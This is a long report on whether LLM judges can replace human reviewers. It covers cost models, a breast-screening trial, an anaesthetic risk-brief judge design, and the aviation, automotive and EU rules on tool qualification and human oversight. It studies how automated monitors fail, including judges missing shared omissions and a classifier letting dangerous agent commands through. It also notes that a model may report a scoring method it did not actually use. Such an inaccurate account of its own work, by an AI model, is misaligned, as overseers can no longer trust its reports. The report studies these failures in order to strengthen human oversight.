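| m_R | Share of faults that get through when people review everything |
| L | Average harm from a fault that gets through, in money |

The bracket is the organisation's gain on each item, which is the reviewing time saved minus the cost of running the judge and any additional harm. If the judge catches more faults than people do, the harm term becomes a benefit. If the bracket is zero or negative, no volume of work will make the judge worthwhile.

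An ordinary software change that needs half an hour of review at $100 an hour costs $50 to review. If a judge escalates 10% of changes and people audit 2% of the rest, the time saved is worth $44.10 per change. Running the judge costs $3.25 per change, as at Cloudflare. If 5% of changes are faulty, 30% of faults get through with the judge in place compared with 20% under human review, and each fault costs $500 to fix, the additional harm is $2.50 per change. The net gain is then $38.35 per change. If the organisation runs four validations a year, each taking 400 hours, they cost $160,000 in total, and the judge breaks even at about 4,200 changes a year, or 17 per working day. On these assumptions, the judge would pay for itself in a fairly small company even though more faults get through than with human review.

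Now suppose that only one item in 1,000 is faulty, but each missed fault causes $1 million of harm. With the other costs unchanged, using the judge saves $40.85 per item before counting harm. If the judge misses five percentage points more of the faults than reviewers do, the additional harm averages $50 per item, so using it loses money at any volume. To break even, the difference would have to be below about four points.

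Showing that the difference is so small is itself expensive. If the judge and the reviewers each miss about 20% of faults, estimating the difference to within four percentage points takes roughly 770 faulty cases for each. Giving both the same cases would reduce that number if they tend to miss the same faults, but reviewers would still have to work through hundreds of faulty items under realistic conditions. Few organisations have measured their reviewers' miss rate, so most have no baseline to compare the judge with.

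The model is crude. It treats harm as an average, although one catastrophic fault may matter more than many small ones, and it puts a price on injuries that an organisation may have no right to trade against reviewers' hours. It also values saved time at its full cost, which overstates the benefit if the next stage of the work can't handle the extra output. The model is mainly useful for showing which number matters most. For routine software, this is usually the volume of work. For dangerous work, it is the difference between the two miss rates, which takes the most evidence to establish.

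### What it took to remove a second reader

In breast screening, the evidence is strong enough to support removing a human check. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested software (not a language model) that scores each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, who could see the software's markings, and the rest went to one. The software therefore replaced only the second reading of lower-scoring scans.

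The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading, then followed them for two years to count interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. Some of these cancers grow after the scan, but others were already there and the readers missed them. Interval cancers therefore show what a screening method misses, without relying on a radiologist's opinion as the correct answer.

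Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by about 44%. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the target but does not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. Even with 106,000 women, there were only about 175 interval cancers to compare.

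Few software companies could run such a trial, and most would not need to, but it did several things that published studies of LLM judges mostly do not. It randomly assigned live cases to the new arrangement or the human one it would replace, then waited for missed faults to become apparent. It also tested the whole arrangement, including how radiologists responded to the software's markings, rather than the software alone.

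The trial took almost five years from its first participants in April 2021 to its final results. An organisation that replaces its judge's model every few months would retire the model before a comparable trial could finish. It would have to keep an older judge for longer, find outcomes that appear sooner than interval cancers do, or show that the evidence for one model applies to the next.

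## A safety argument for a judge, tested on anaesthetic risk assessment

An organisation that wants to use a judge in safety-critical work without a trial like MASAI has to argue that the judge's mistakes are unlikely to hurt anyone, based on its design, its test results and the checks around it. Clegg and colleagues examine how such an argument might go for a judge that checks risk assessments made before surgery, and whether the judge's scores could count as evidence of safety. They built a small working version with help from a senior anaesthetist, but present it as an illustrative design. They give no error rates because, they say, these would depend on the model.

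### A risk buried in the record

Before an operation under general anaesthetic, clinic staff read the patient's record and write a short assessment of what could go wrong. Clegg and colleagues chose past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, as the hazard. Anaesthetists routinely give patients much more oxygen than room air contains. In someone who has had bleomycin, this can severely scar the lungs, even years after treatment. *Prophylactic Use of Continuous Positive Airway Pressure to Operative Lung* explains that bleomycin, iron and oxygen form a complex that damages DNA, and that the lungs lack the enzyme that inactivates the drug.

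Doctors disagree about the size of the risk. *Anticancer Chemotherapy and it's Anaesthetic Implications (Current Concepts)* describes an early report of five patients who received more than 39% oxygen during surgery, developed acute respiratory failure and died. It also describes a later study of 77 patients who received more than 40%, none of whom died or developed that condition. The later study concluded that restricting oxygen was unnecessary, but no deaths among 77 patients is compatible with a death rate of almost 4%. *Anaesthesia after neoadjuvant chemotherapy, immunotherapy or radiotherapy* recommends avoiding high oxygen concentrations to be safe. *Review of cancer therapies for the perioperative physician* gives a working limit of 30% but acknowledges that the data conflict.

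This disagreement matters less for the risk assessment than for the operation. The assessment has to mention bleomycin so that the anaesthetist can decide how much oxygen is safe, but it doesn't have to settle that question itself. If it leaves the drug out, the anaesthetist may not know there is a decision to make.

The treatment can be hard to find in a patient's record. The anaesthetist who advised Clegg and colleagues remembers hospitals putting a warning sticker on the front of paper notes, whereas a digital record may show the same warning as one flag among many. The anaesthetist on the morning of surgery is the main safeguard, but clinic nurses, the surgeon and the oncologist may also notice the treatment. They don't all depend on the same file, since a nurse can ask the patient about past cancer treatment and an oncologist may remember giving it.

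### How the judge scores a brief

In the design, language models play all the clinical roles. A surgeon agent proposes an operation. An anaesthetist agent then reads the record, writes a risk brief and names the specialists to consult. Each specialist agent, such as a cardiologist or a respiratory doctor, writes its own brief from the same record and quotes the passages that support it. Finally, a judge compares the anaesthetist agent's brief with each specialist's. Clegg and colleagues point out that hospitals do not work this way, but the arrangement gives the judge something to compare the brief with.

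For each comparison, the judge gives five sub-scores between 0 and 1:

| Sub-score | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | Share of the specialist's risks that the brief also lists |
| Critical items | 30% | Whether the brief meets every safety rule that applies to the patient |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Whether the brief is vague or contradicts the evidence |
| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether the brief ranks the main risks in the same order |
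| Actionability | 10% | Whether the brief gives the same monitoring, preparation and reasons to delay |

The overall score out of 100 is

S = 100 × (0.3C + 0.3K + 0.2F + 0.1P + 0.1A)

with the letters standing for the sub-scores in the order of the table. A score of 90 or more earns the grade High, 70 to 89 is Medium, 40 to 69 is Low, and anything below 40 is Very Low.

The safety rules, which the paper calls quality gates, come from a short list for each specialty. One rule for kidney specialists calls for delaying surgery if the patient's potassium is 6.0 or higher. If the evidence shows that a rule applies and the brief doesn't reflect it, the judge records a miss. One major miss limits the critical items score to 0.4, and several limit it to 0.2. Any major miss also caps the overall score at 69 and sends the case to a person.

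### Two briefs that leave out bleomycin

Suppose one of the rules requires the brief to mention any past bleomycin treatment. (None of the rules quoted in the paper does.) The anaesthetist agent misses the treatment in two invented cases. In the first, the respiratory agent finds it in an old letter. In the second, no agent finds it. The other four sub-scores are the same in both:

| | Specialist finds bleomycin | No agent finds bleomycin |
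|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9, worth 27 points | 0.9, worth 27 points |
| Critical items | 0.4, worth 12 points | 1.0, worth 30 points |
| Correctness and specificity | 0.95, worth 19 points | 0.95, worth 19 points |
| Prioritisation | 0.9, worth 9 points | 0.9, worth 9 points |
| Actionability | 0.9, worth 9 points | 0.9, worth 9 points |
| Weighted total | 76 | 94 |
| Final result | 69, Low, sent to a person | 94, High |

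The design works well in the first case. The reviewer learns that the brief omits bleomycin and can follow a link to the letter. The cap is essential because a score of 76 would otherwise earn a Medium grade. A brief that scored zero on critical items but had perfect scores on everything else would still reach 70, which is also Medium.

In the second case, the critical items score stays at 1.0 because nothing in the evidence triggers the rule. The brief is as dangerous as the first one but scores 25 points more. The gap would be wider if bleomycin was the one item in ten that the first brief failed to match. Bleomycin is not on the specialist's list in the second case, so coverage would rise from nine out of ten to nine out of nine, and the total from 94 to 97.

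Clegg and colleagues recognise that both agents could make the same error and that the judge couldn't detect it, but they report no instance of this. They also expect that an anaesthetist using the system might take the judge's approval to mean that the brief has no critical omissions. A High grade could therefore leave the patient worse off than having no judge, if the anaesthetist relies on it instead of searching the record.

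This is a common-cause failure, and the agents' shared model is only one possible cause. Another is the record they all read. If another hospital gave the bleomycin and its letter never arrived, specialist agents built on different models would all miss it.

### Objections to the scores

Much of the paper deals with the less obvious problem that the judge may not calculate its scores by the method it reports. When asked, the model defined coverage as the number of matched items divided by the specialist's total. But the instructions it had drafted for the judge specified only the percentage of important risks that the brief also captures, with no formula. Even with a formula, a language model may produce a plausible number without doing the division.

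The definition of coverage is inconsistent even within the paper, which calls it a "Jacquard Index". This presumably means the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. If a specialist lists ten risks, the brief lists 20 and they share eight, coverage is 0.8 by the model's formula but 0.36 by the Jaccard index, which changes the overall score by 13 points.

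A program could do the division reliably, but the model would still have to decide which items match. In one test, the anaesthetist agent rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as SpO₂, and Clegg and colleagues ask what evidence could show that the judge would recognise every such variant. SpO₂ is an estimate from a finger clip and can differ from a measurement on arterial blood, so whether the two terms match depends on the clinical question. Requiring all the agents to use one vocabulary would make their briefs easier to compare, but it would not standardise what doctors have already written in the record.

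Other parts of the scoring are undefined. The instructions require the judge to "penalise" inaccurate statements but don't specify by how much, or whether the penalty should depend on how dangerous the error is. If a brief wrongly says that a patient has no stent, the judge might take 0.1 or 0.5 off the correctness score. The first would lower the total by two points and the second by ten, so a brief that would otherwise score 94 could be graded High or Medium for the same mistake. The phrase "factually supported" is just as open to interpretation.

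Clegg and colleagues also worry that the softer scores can outweigh the critical ones. The correctness score applies only to the risks in the brief, so a brief can earn all 20 points while leaving out the risk that matters most. A brief can also lose specificity points for harmless wording. An anaesthetist who reads "low oxygen" knows what it means for the operation, so deducting points for omitting the 88% figure could trigger a human review without making the patient safer.

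The judge's written explanation does not resolve any of this, because a model can give a convincing account of how it reached a score even if it did so in some other way. The copied passages are better evidence because a person can check them against the record, but Clegg and colleagues found them hard to match with the briefs, so checking could take a long time.

The system also worked better with fewer rules. Long instructions confused the agents, so the team had to shorten most of the specialists' profiles. Clegg and colleagues think more development could overcome this. Until then, adding a rule for every rare hazard could make the agents less reliable on the common ones, so developers would have to weigh a rule about bleomycin against rules for other hazards.

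### Whether better scores would catch the omission

Clegg and colleagues conclude that a judge in a safety-critical setting needs explicit instructions on how to quantify each score, traceable evidence, and proof that the calculations are deterministic, which in practice means having a program do them. Whoever sets the weights should also justify them by the risk to the patient. These are reasonable demands, and they would fix much of what is wrong with the scores. They would not catch the omission in the second case:

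| Demand | Effect when no agent finds bleomycin |
|---|---|
| Explicit quantities | The critical items score is still 1.0, because no rule applies to the evidence the agents collected |
| Traceable evidence | Every statement in the brief has a source, but the missing statement has nothing to trace |
| Calculation by a program | The program correctly calculates 94 |
| Weights based on risk | Doubling the weight of critical items to 60%, and shrinking the others in proportion, raises the score to 97 |

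The last row shows that giving more weight to safety can make a shared omission look safer. A heavier weight helps only if the agents have found the evidence that the critical items score depends on.

A simple calculation separates the two problems. Suppose the anaesthetist agent has already missed bleomycin. Let *s* be the probability that a specialist agent finds it, and *d* the probability that the judge then notices that the brief doesn't mention it. The omission goes undetected with probability

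1 − sd

If *s* is 60% and *d* is 90%, 46% of these omissions go undetected. Even if better scoring raised *d* to 100%, 40% would still go undetected. Raising *s* to 90% without changing the judge would reduce the undetected share to 19%. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that an organisation should measure how well its agents find evidence before it spends much on refining the score.

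The design also has a flaw that could make *s* very low. The anaesthetist agent chooses which specialists to consult. If it hasn't noticed the bleomycin, it has less reason to consult a respiratory specialist, so it may leave out the reviewer most likely to find the mistake in its brief. Choosing specialists by a fixed rule, or always running all of them, would avoid this but take some extra computing.

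### Looking for what is missing

For a hazard that doctors already know about, the most promising addition is a program that checks for it without relying on any agent to notice it. The program could search the whole record for "bleomycin" and for the names of treatments that include it. The treatment names matter because a letter may say only that the patient had ABVD, a standard drug combination for Hodgkin lymphoma in which the B stands for bleomycin. Such a search costs little to run, but it would still miss a misspelling, an unreadable scan or a letter that never reached the record.

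Handling a lack of evidence differently would help with missing letters. In the current design, a rule has no effect unless the evidence supports it, so "no bleomycin found" has the same result as "this patient never had bleomycin". The judge can mark something as unknown only when it is classifying a disagreement. A stricter rule would require a definite answer. If the record mentioned testicular cancer in 2004 but didn't list the drugs, the case would go to a nurse, who could ask the patient or the hospital that treated the cancer. But this rule would escalate more cases, particularly where records are incomplete.

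An organisation can test both measures by planting bleomycin in realistic records, in prominent and obscure places, and counting how often each stage finds it. A convincing test would need hundreds of such records, but it would produce estimates of *s* and *d*, which the paper does not provide.

None of this helps with a hazard that nobody has listed. According to Clegg and colleagues, a person still has to compare the output with the source material to check for omissions in general. They cite a system whose extensive safeguards around the model made omissions much less likely but did not eliminate the risk. A safety case must therefore show either that omissions will be rare or that an omission would not contribute to a known hazard. For the anaesthetic brief, the second option would require a safeguard that doesn't rely on the brief, such as the anaesthetist's own reading of the record.

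That reading takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. If an anaesthetist must still read the whole record, the agents and the judge provide a second opinion but do not relieve the bottleneck. The second opinion could still benefit the patient, especially if the anaesthetist reads the record before seeing the grade, but it doesn't support the argument that judges can replace human review.

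### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

The safety case itself also needs review, which can be another bottleneck. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may be tempted to give this work to a language model as well.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that this would work. They found 14 works that proposed using language models to write safety arguments, look for weaknesses in them or translate them into formal logic. Only eight tested the idea, and none convinced the researchers that the ability would extend to a full safety argument in any field.

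Their criticism of the tests also applies to anyone who evaluates a judge. Four works quizzed a model on the notation used in safety cases, which it could have learned from online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce something people had written. In one of these, a model looked for reasons to doubt 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the reasons people had listed. These six tests used published examples, which the model may have seen in training and which were much smaller than real safety cases.

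Graydon and Lehman expect models to do badly on unusual cases. Their memorandum, as quoted in Digitpatrox's *NASA finds generative AI can’t be trusted*, uses the example of a submersible Lotus. A person would see that the normal standards for keeping water out of a car might not apply, but a model trained on ordinary safety arguments might miss this. Bleomycin creates a similar exception, since it makes a routine amount of oxygen dangerous for one patient. The Lotus example is an argument rather than a test result, and newer models may well handle such cases better.

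Their point about supervision is likely to last longer. If a model drafts or reviews an argument, people have to check its work. That is a different task from reviewing the argument themselves, and nobody has measured how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman therefore want experiments on people and models working together. They also doubt that the savings would be large, because thinking is the expensive part of a safety argument. If models are good at recalling common weaknesses, an organisation could get some of the same benefit by giving its human reviewers a checklist.

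Yu and colleagues tested the reviewing task directly by giving four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four assurance cases, covering an infusion pump, two automotive systems and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three styles of instruction and five repeats, for a total of 960 reviews. The models also rated each case from 1 (a perfect argument) to 5 (an argument full of errors).

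The models' average ratings were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they did not agree on individual ratings. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is zero when raters agree only as often as chance would predict. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative for nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and instructions. This probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the measure treats the difference between a 3 and a 4 the same as the difference between a 1 and a 5. Even so, the low agreement is a reason not to read much into a single model's score.

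There was no agreed list of faults to compare the reviews with, so the miss rate is unknown. One assessor with experience of safety cases rated every review, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. On a scale where 1 is best, the reviews produced with the most detailed instructions scored between 1.1 and 2.05 for informativeness and between 1.9 and 3.9 for usefulness. Evidently, a review could explain a supposed problem clearly without telling the developer much of value. Some criticisms were about supporting documents that existed but that the researchers could not supply.

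The results most relevant to the bleomycin problem are those for known faults in the cases. In the infusion pump case, the claim that the pump guards against overdoses had no supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 spotted this in one of its reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash spotted it too, but also flagged a second claim that did have evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models missed some of the unfinished parts of the arguments, which should be among the easiest omissions to find because safety cases have a standard symbol for marking them. Leading models have improved since, but the study offers no support for relying on a model to find unmarked omissions.

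Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help human reviewers but cannot yet replace them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes using a classifier to grade the objections that a model raises against a safety case. In earlier work, two safety experts checked these objections. The classifier might save the experts some time, but it can grade only the objections it receives, so it would not catch the omission if the model failed to raise the possibility that the patient has had bleomycin.

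Graydon and Lehman point out a drawback to trying such tools on less dangerous systems first. People usually monitor those systems less closely, so the places where failure is most tolerable are "those that produce the least reliable feedback". For anaesthetic briefs, a hospital could partly avoid this by running the agents and the judge alongside its existing clinic and hiding the results from staff until they had finished their own assessments. No patient would depend on the judge, and comparing the two sets of results would reveal omissions that the judge approved and the staff caught, though not those that both missed.

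## What safety standards and law require when software replaces a human check

Before a hospital or manufacturer lets an automated judge replace a human check, it may have to satisfy a safety standard or a law. Safety engineers wrote rules for this long before language models existed, because they already used software to check other software. If a tool takes over a check and nobody verifies its output, the tool must be shown to be as trustworthy as the check it replaces. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aviation version of the rule, which requires confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. The Aerospace Industries Association describes the aim as assurance that a tool performs at the same level as a person would.

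The tool is compared with the check that the standard prescribes, so Monperrus's point that human review sets a low bar carries little weight here. A reviewer who skims the code is not carrying out that check.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, which the FAA, the American regulator, accepts in *AC 20-115D* (2017). DO-178C grades software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. Developers have to qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the tool's output, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020).

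There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs). The most demanding, TQL-1, has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, and Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, describe how the level depends on the software and on what the tool could get wrong:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
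| Miss an error, where its output also justifies cutting another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an agent writes level A code and an LLM judge reviews it. The judge only reads the code, so it can miss an error but can't insert one. If it replaces only the code review, it needs TQL-5, which requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. If the developers also run fewer tests because the judge approved the code, the judge needs TQL-4.

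The agent would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its work, but it needs no qualification if a qualified tool verifies it. Pothon describes a similar arrangement with conventional code generators, in which one unqualified generator writes the code and a second generator and a comparison program check it. The checking tools need only TQL-5, even for level A software. In principle, then, an unqualified agent could write the most critical code on an aircraft if its judge were qualified at TQL-5, the lowest level.

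Pothon attaches conditions that make this difficult. The checking tool must check everything that DO-178C requires of a code review, including whether the code meets its detailed requirements, fits the architecture and contains no undocumented functions. Developers need other methods to check properties such as the code's longest possible running time. They also can't reduce testing of the finished software, although they sometimes can with a qualified generator. This is one specialist's opinion, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject without reaching agreement.

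### Where a language model doesn't fit

To qualify a tool under DO-330, a developer must first document its intended behaviour and the limits of what it covers, according to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical proof to search for bugs. For ESBMC, this could be a list of the kinds of bug it looks for and how far it searches. An instruction to a judge to "find any serious defect" sets no such limits. A developer could give the judge a narrower job, such as checking that every requirement has matching code, but would then need something else to do the rest of the reviewer's work.

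Another obstacle is that a language model's output can vary. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) notes that even a TQL-5 plan must cover how developers will ensure the tool is deterministic. They could run a fixed copy of a model with random choice turned off, so that the same code always gets the same verdict. But the judge might still approve a faulty function every time, then reject it after someone renames a variable. Engineers can often infer from a conventional tool's design how it will treat similar inputs, but with a language model they have to rely on testing a sample of inputs.

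The supplier can also change the model. The ESBMC survey warns that a tool may need to be requalified after each release that changes its capabilities. ESBMC's users can stay on the version they qualified, whereas a company that rents a model over the internet may lose access when the supplier withdraws it. An aircraft manufacturer that expects to maintain its software for decades would probably need to hold its own copy of the model.

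DO-330 also partly addresses what Clegg and colleagues call the problem of "who judges the judge". According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, if a tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, any other tool used to develop or verify it also needs qualification, unless someone verifies that other tool's output. The rule doesn't apply at TQL-5. If a judge needs TQL-4 and its developers use a second model to label the test cases, they must either have people check the labels or qualify the second model too.

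### The tool confidence level in cars

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, whose part 8 classifies each tool by its possible impact and by the chance that something else will catch its mistakes. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* sets out the result, the tool confidence level (TCL):

| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that its mistake will be detected | Level | Qualification |
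|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes | Lower | TCL3 | Needed |

Reactive Systems applies this to its own testing tool. It rates most false alarms TCL1, presumably because an engineer will look into them. It rates undetected faults TCL3, because a test report with no failures gives nobody a reason to look further. When an LLM judge misses a fault, nobody has a reason to look further either.

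In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe an LLM reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. They estimate that checking related documents against one another by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. They recommend tuning the reviewer to miss as little as possible, even if it raises more false alarms, whereas OpenAI made the opposite choice for its code reviewer.

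Di Miscio and Saracino accept that their review tool could miss an error but expect it to rate TCL1, which requires no qualification. That rating relies partly on continued human review, and they rule out using the tool as the only evidence that requirements are adequate. If NVIDIA removed the human reviewers, it would remove one of the reasons for the low rating, and the tool could move to TCL3. The standard therefore requires the least of an automated judge when human review still limits throughput.

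Even with human reviewers, "high" confidence requires evidence that they catch what the judge misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. Engineers who review requirements professionally should do much better, but Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency after missed faults as a risk.

For tools that need qualification, Siemens notes that ISO 26262 offers four methods. One is a record of successful use, which counts only for the version used. Two others rely on how the supplier developed the tool, and buyers of a commercial language model rarely see enough of its training to assess that. The remaining method is to validate the tool by testing it, which involves the sample sizes and costs described earlier.

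*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes keeping fault detection high with very few people. AI tools would write and review the software, and conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage would validate the results. Slotosch describes the concept as mostly theoretical. The approach should work best for faults in the code itself, since these measures can't reveal missing requirements.

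### Independence between checks

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires the people who assess a system's safety to be independent of those who built it. How independent they must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. An LLM judge cannot fill that role, although an assessor could use one as a tool. DO-178C is more flexible about checking the software itself. Where it requires someone other than the developer to verify an item, it also accepts a tool that does an equivalent job.

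The technical parts of IEC 61508 also require independence. If one piece of software performs both safety and non-safety functions, developers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. By the same reasoning, a company that runs its agent and its judge on one model might have to hold the agent to the same standard as the judge.

For hardware, engineers often describe shared failures with a beta factor, β, the share of one channel's failures whose cause also disables the other. If each channel fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about

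βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The guidance in IEC 61508 suggests values of β up to about 10%. At 10%, two judges that each err on 8% of cases would both err on about 1.3%. With the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between frontier models, the figure is 4.8%. The hardware method was not meant for language models, and an engineer who treated two judges like two pressure sensors could greatly underestimate how often both err.

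DO-330 suggests ways to keep a tool and the tool that checks it from failing for the same reason. As Pothon quotes it, one way is to have separate staff develop the two tools, and another is to use a different technical approach, as when someone checks an algebraic answer by a second method. He adds that the tools can't share components such as code libraries. Models from two companies nominally meet the first suggestion, but they may have learned from much of the same text, and their errors are correlated. A program that runs tests or proves properties of the code is a better candidate for the second suggestion.

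### Guidance written for AI

Standards bodies are adapting these rules to AI, but little of the new guidance directly covers a judge that replaces a reviewer. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) discusses using AI to design and develop safety functions. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is meant to build on it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also covers using AI to verify safety functions, which is much closer to a judge's job. Its third part, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

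ISO/PAS 8800, which Ansys dates to December 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, mainly AI that helps to drive the car, such as software that recognises pedestrians. Model Engineering Solutions' *Tool management for compliance* says that many standards related to ISO 26262 give little detailed guidance on managing development tools, so carmakers still depend largely on ISO 26262 itself.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in its NPA 2025-07. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. EASA distinguishes between AI that assists a person, AI that decides under human oversight, and AI that operates with little or no real-time intervention. An automated judge at a gate could fall into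 either of the last two categories, depending on whether anyone can step in before its decision takes effect.

The Air Current reports that the first version of an aviation standard for machine learning will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in which people supply labelled examples. That would probably exclude most LLM judges, because their developers train them largely by other methods.

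### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. An automated judge that reviews ordinary business software would usually fall outside both groups.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

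- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An automated judge can't be the overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires oversight by natural persons. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A school using an exam-marking agent could plausibly satisfy Article 14 by having a judge check every mark while a teacher reviews samples and escalated cases, overrules mistakes and can halt the marking. A teacher who approves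 every mark but has no time to read the scripts might not satisfy it, because the oversight must be effective.

The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because warning people about the bias and training them to resist it may not prevent it. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Wang notes that the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, similarly asks reviewers to be aware of automation bias but does not consider how the tool responds when a reviewer disagrees with it. In his experiment, models often changed their verdicts to agree with colleagues who offered no new evidence. Letting reviewers override an automated judge is therefore safer if the system records the judge's original verdict, so that nobody mistakes its later agreement for a second opinion.

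As with the tool confidence level, the Act's duties are lighter when an automated judge does not replace a human reviewer. A system with a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if it only looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act gives the example of software that checks a teacher's past marks for inconsistencies. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

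An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A judge that checks anaesthetic risk briefs would probably count as medical device software and fall under the later date. Until then, existing medical device law applies to it.

### Decisions reserved for a qualified person

Some laws go further and reserve a decision for a person. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to assess whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether treatment is necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

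The explicit ban covers only decisions that go against the patient, so it seems to leave room for software to speed up approvals. An insurer could therefore use a judge to approve clear requests and escalate the rest, but it couldn't let the judge confirm a denial, however low its measured error rate. A slow queue for the escalated cases could also be a problem, because the law forbids the software to delay care.

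SB 1120 also requires the professional to consider the patient's own circumstances, which matters as much as the licence. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it was accurate, licensed doctors rejected these claims without time to read the files.

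European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A company that adds a human reviewer who nearly always follows the automated judge may therefore still be making a solely automated decision under this law.

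### Who answers when nobody approved the item

Removing the reviewer doesn't free the organisation from responsibility. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim from a passenger who had relied on wrong fare advice from Air Canada's chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

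New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Such a claim will depend little on whether a person or an automated judge approved the faulty code.

It is harder to decide which individual should be held accountable. When a person approves an item, the record names them, but when an automated judge approves it, the people who shaped the result include whoever wrote the judge's instructions, set its threshold and decided how many cases to escalate. Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can make one of these people responsible for the automated check and give them the authority to shut it down.

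Keeping a human reviewer is not necessarily fairer than replacing one with software. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people can be blamed for failures of automated systems that they had little power to control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at her phone. Investigators blamed her inattention, but also cited Uber's poor supervision of its operators and failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

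A developer who has to approve hundreds of an agent's commands is in a similar position. They take on the blame for a dangerous command without a realistic chance of noticing it. This is a serious objection to nominal review, but not to requiring approval from a reviewer who has enough time, the relevant evidence and the authority to refuse. Such a reviewer can prevent harm, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for a careless decision.

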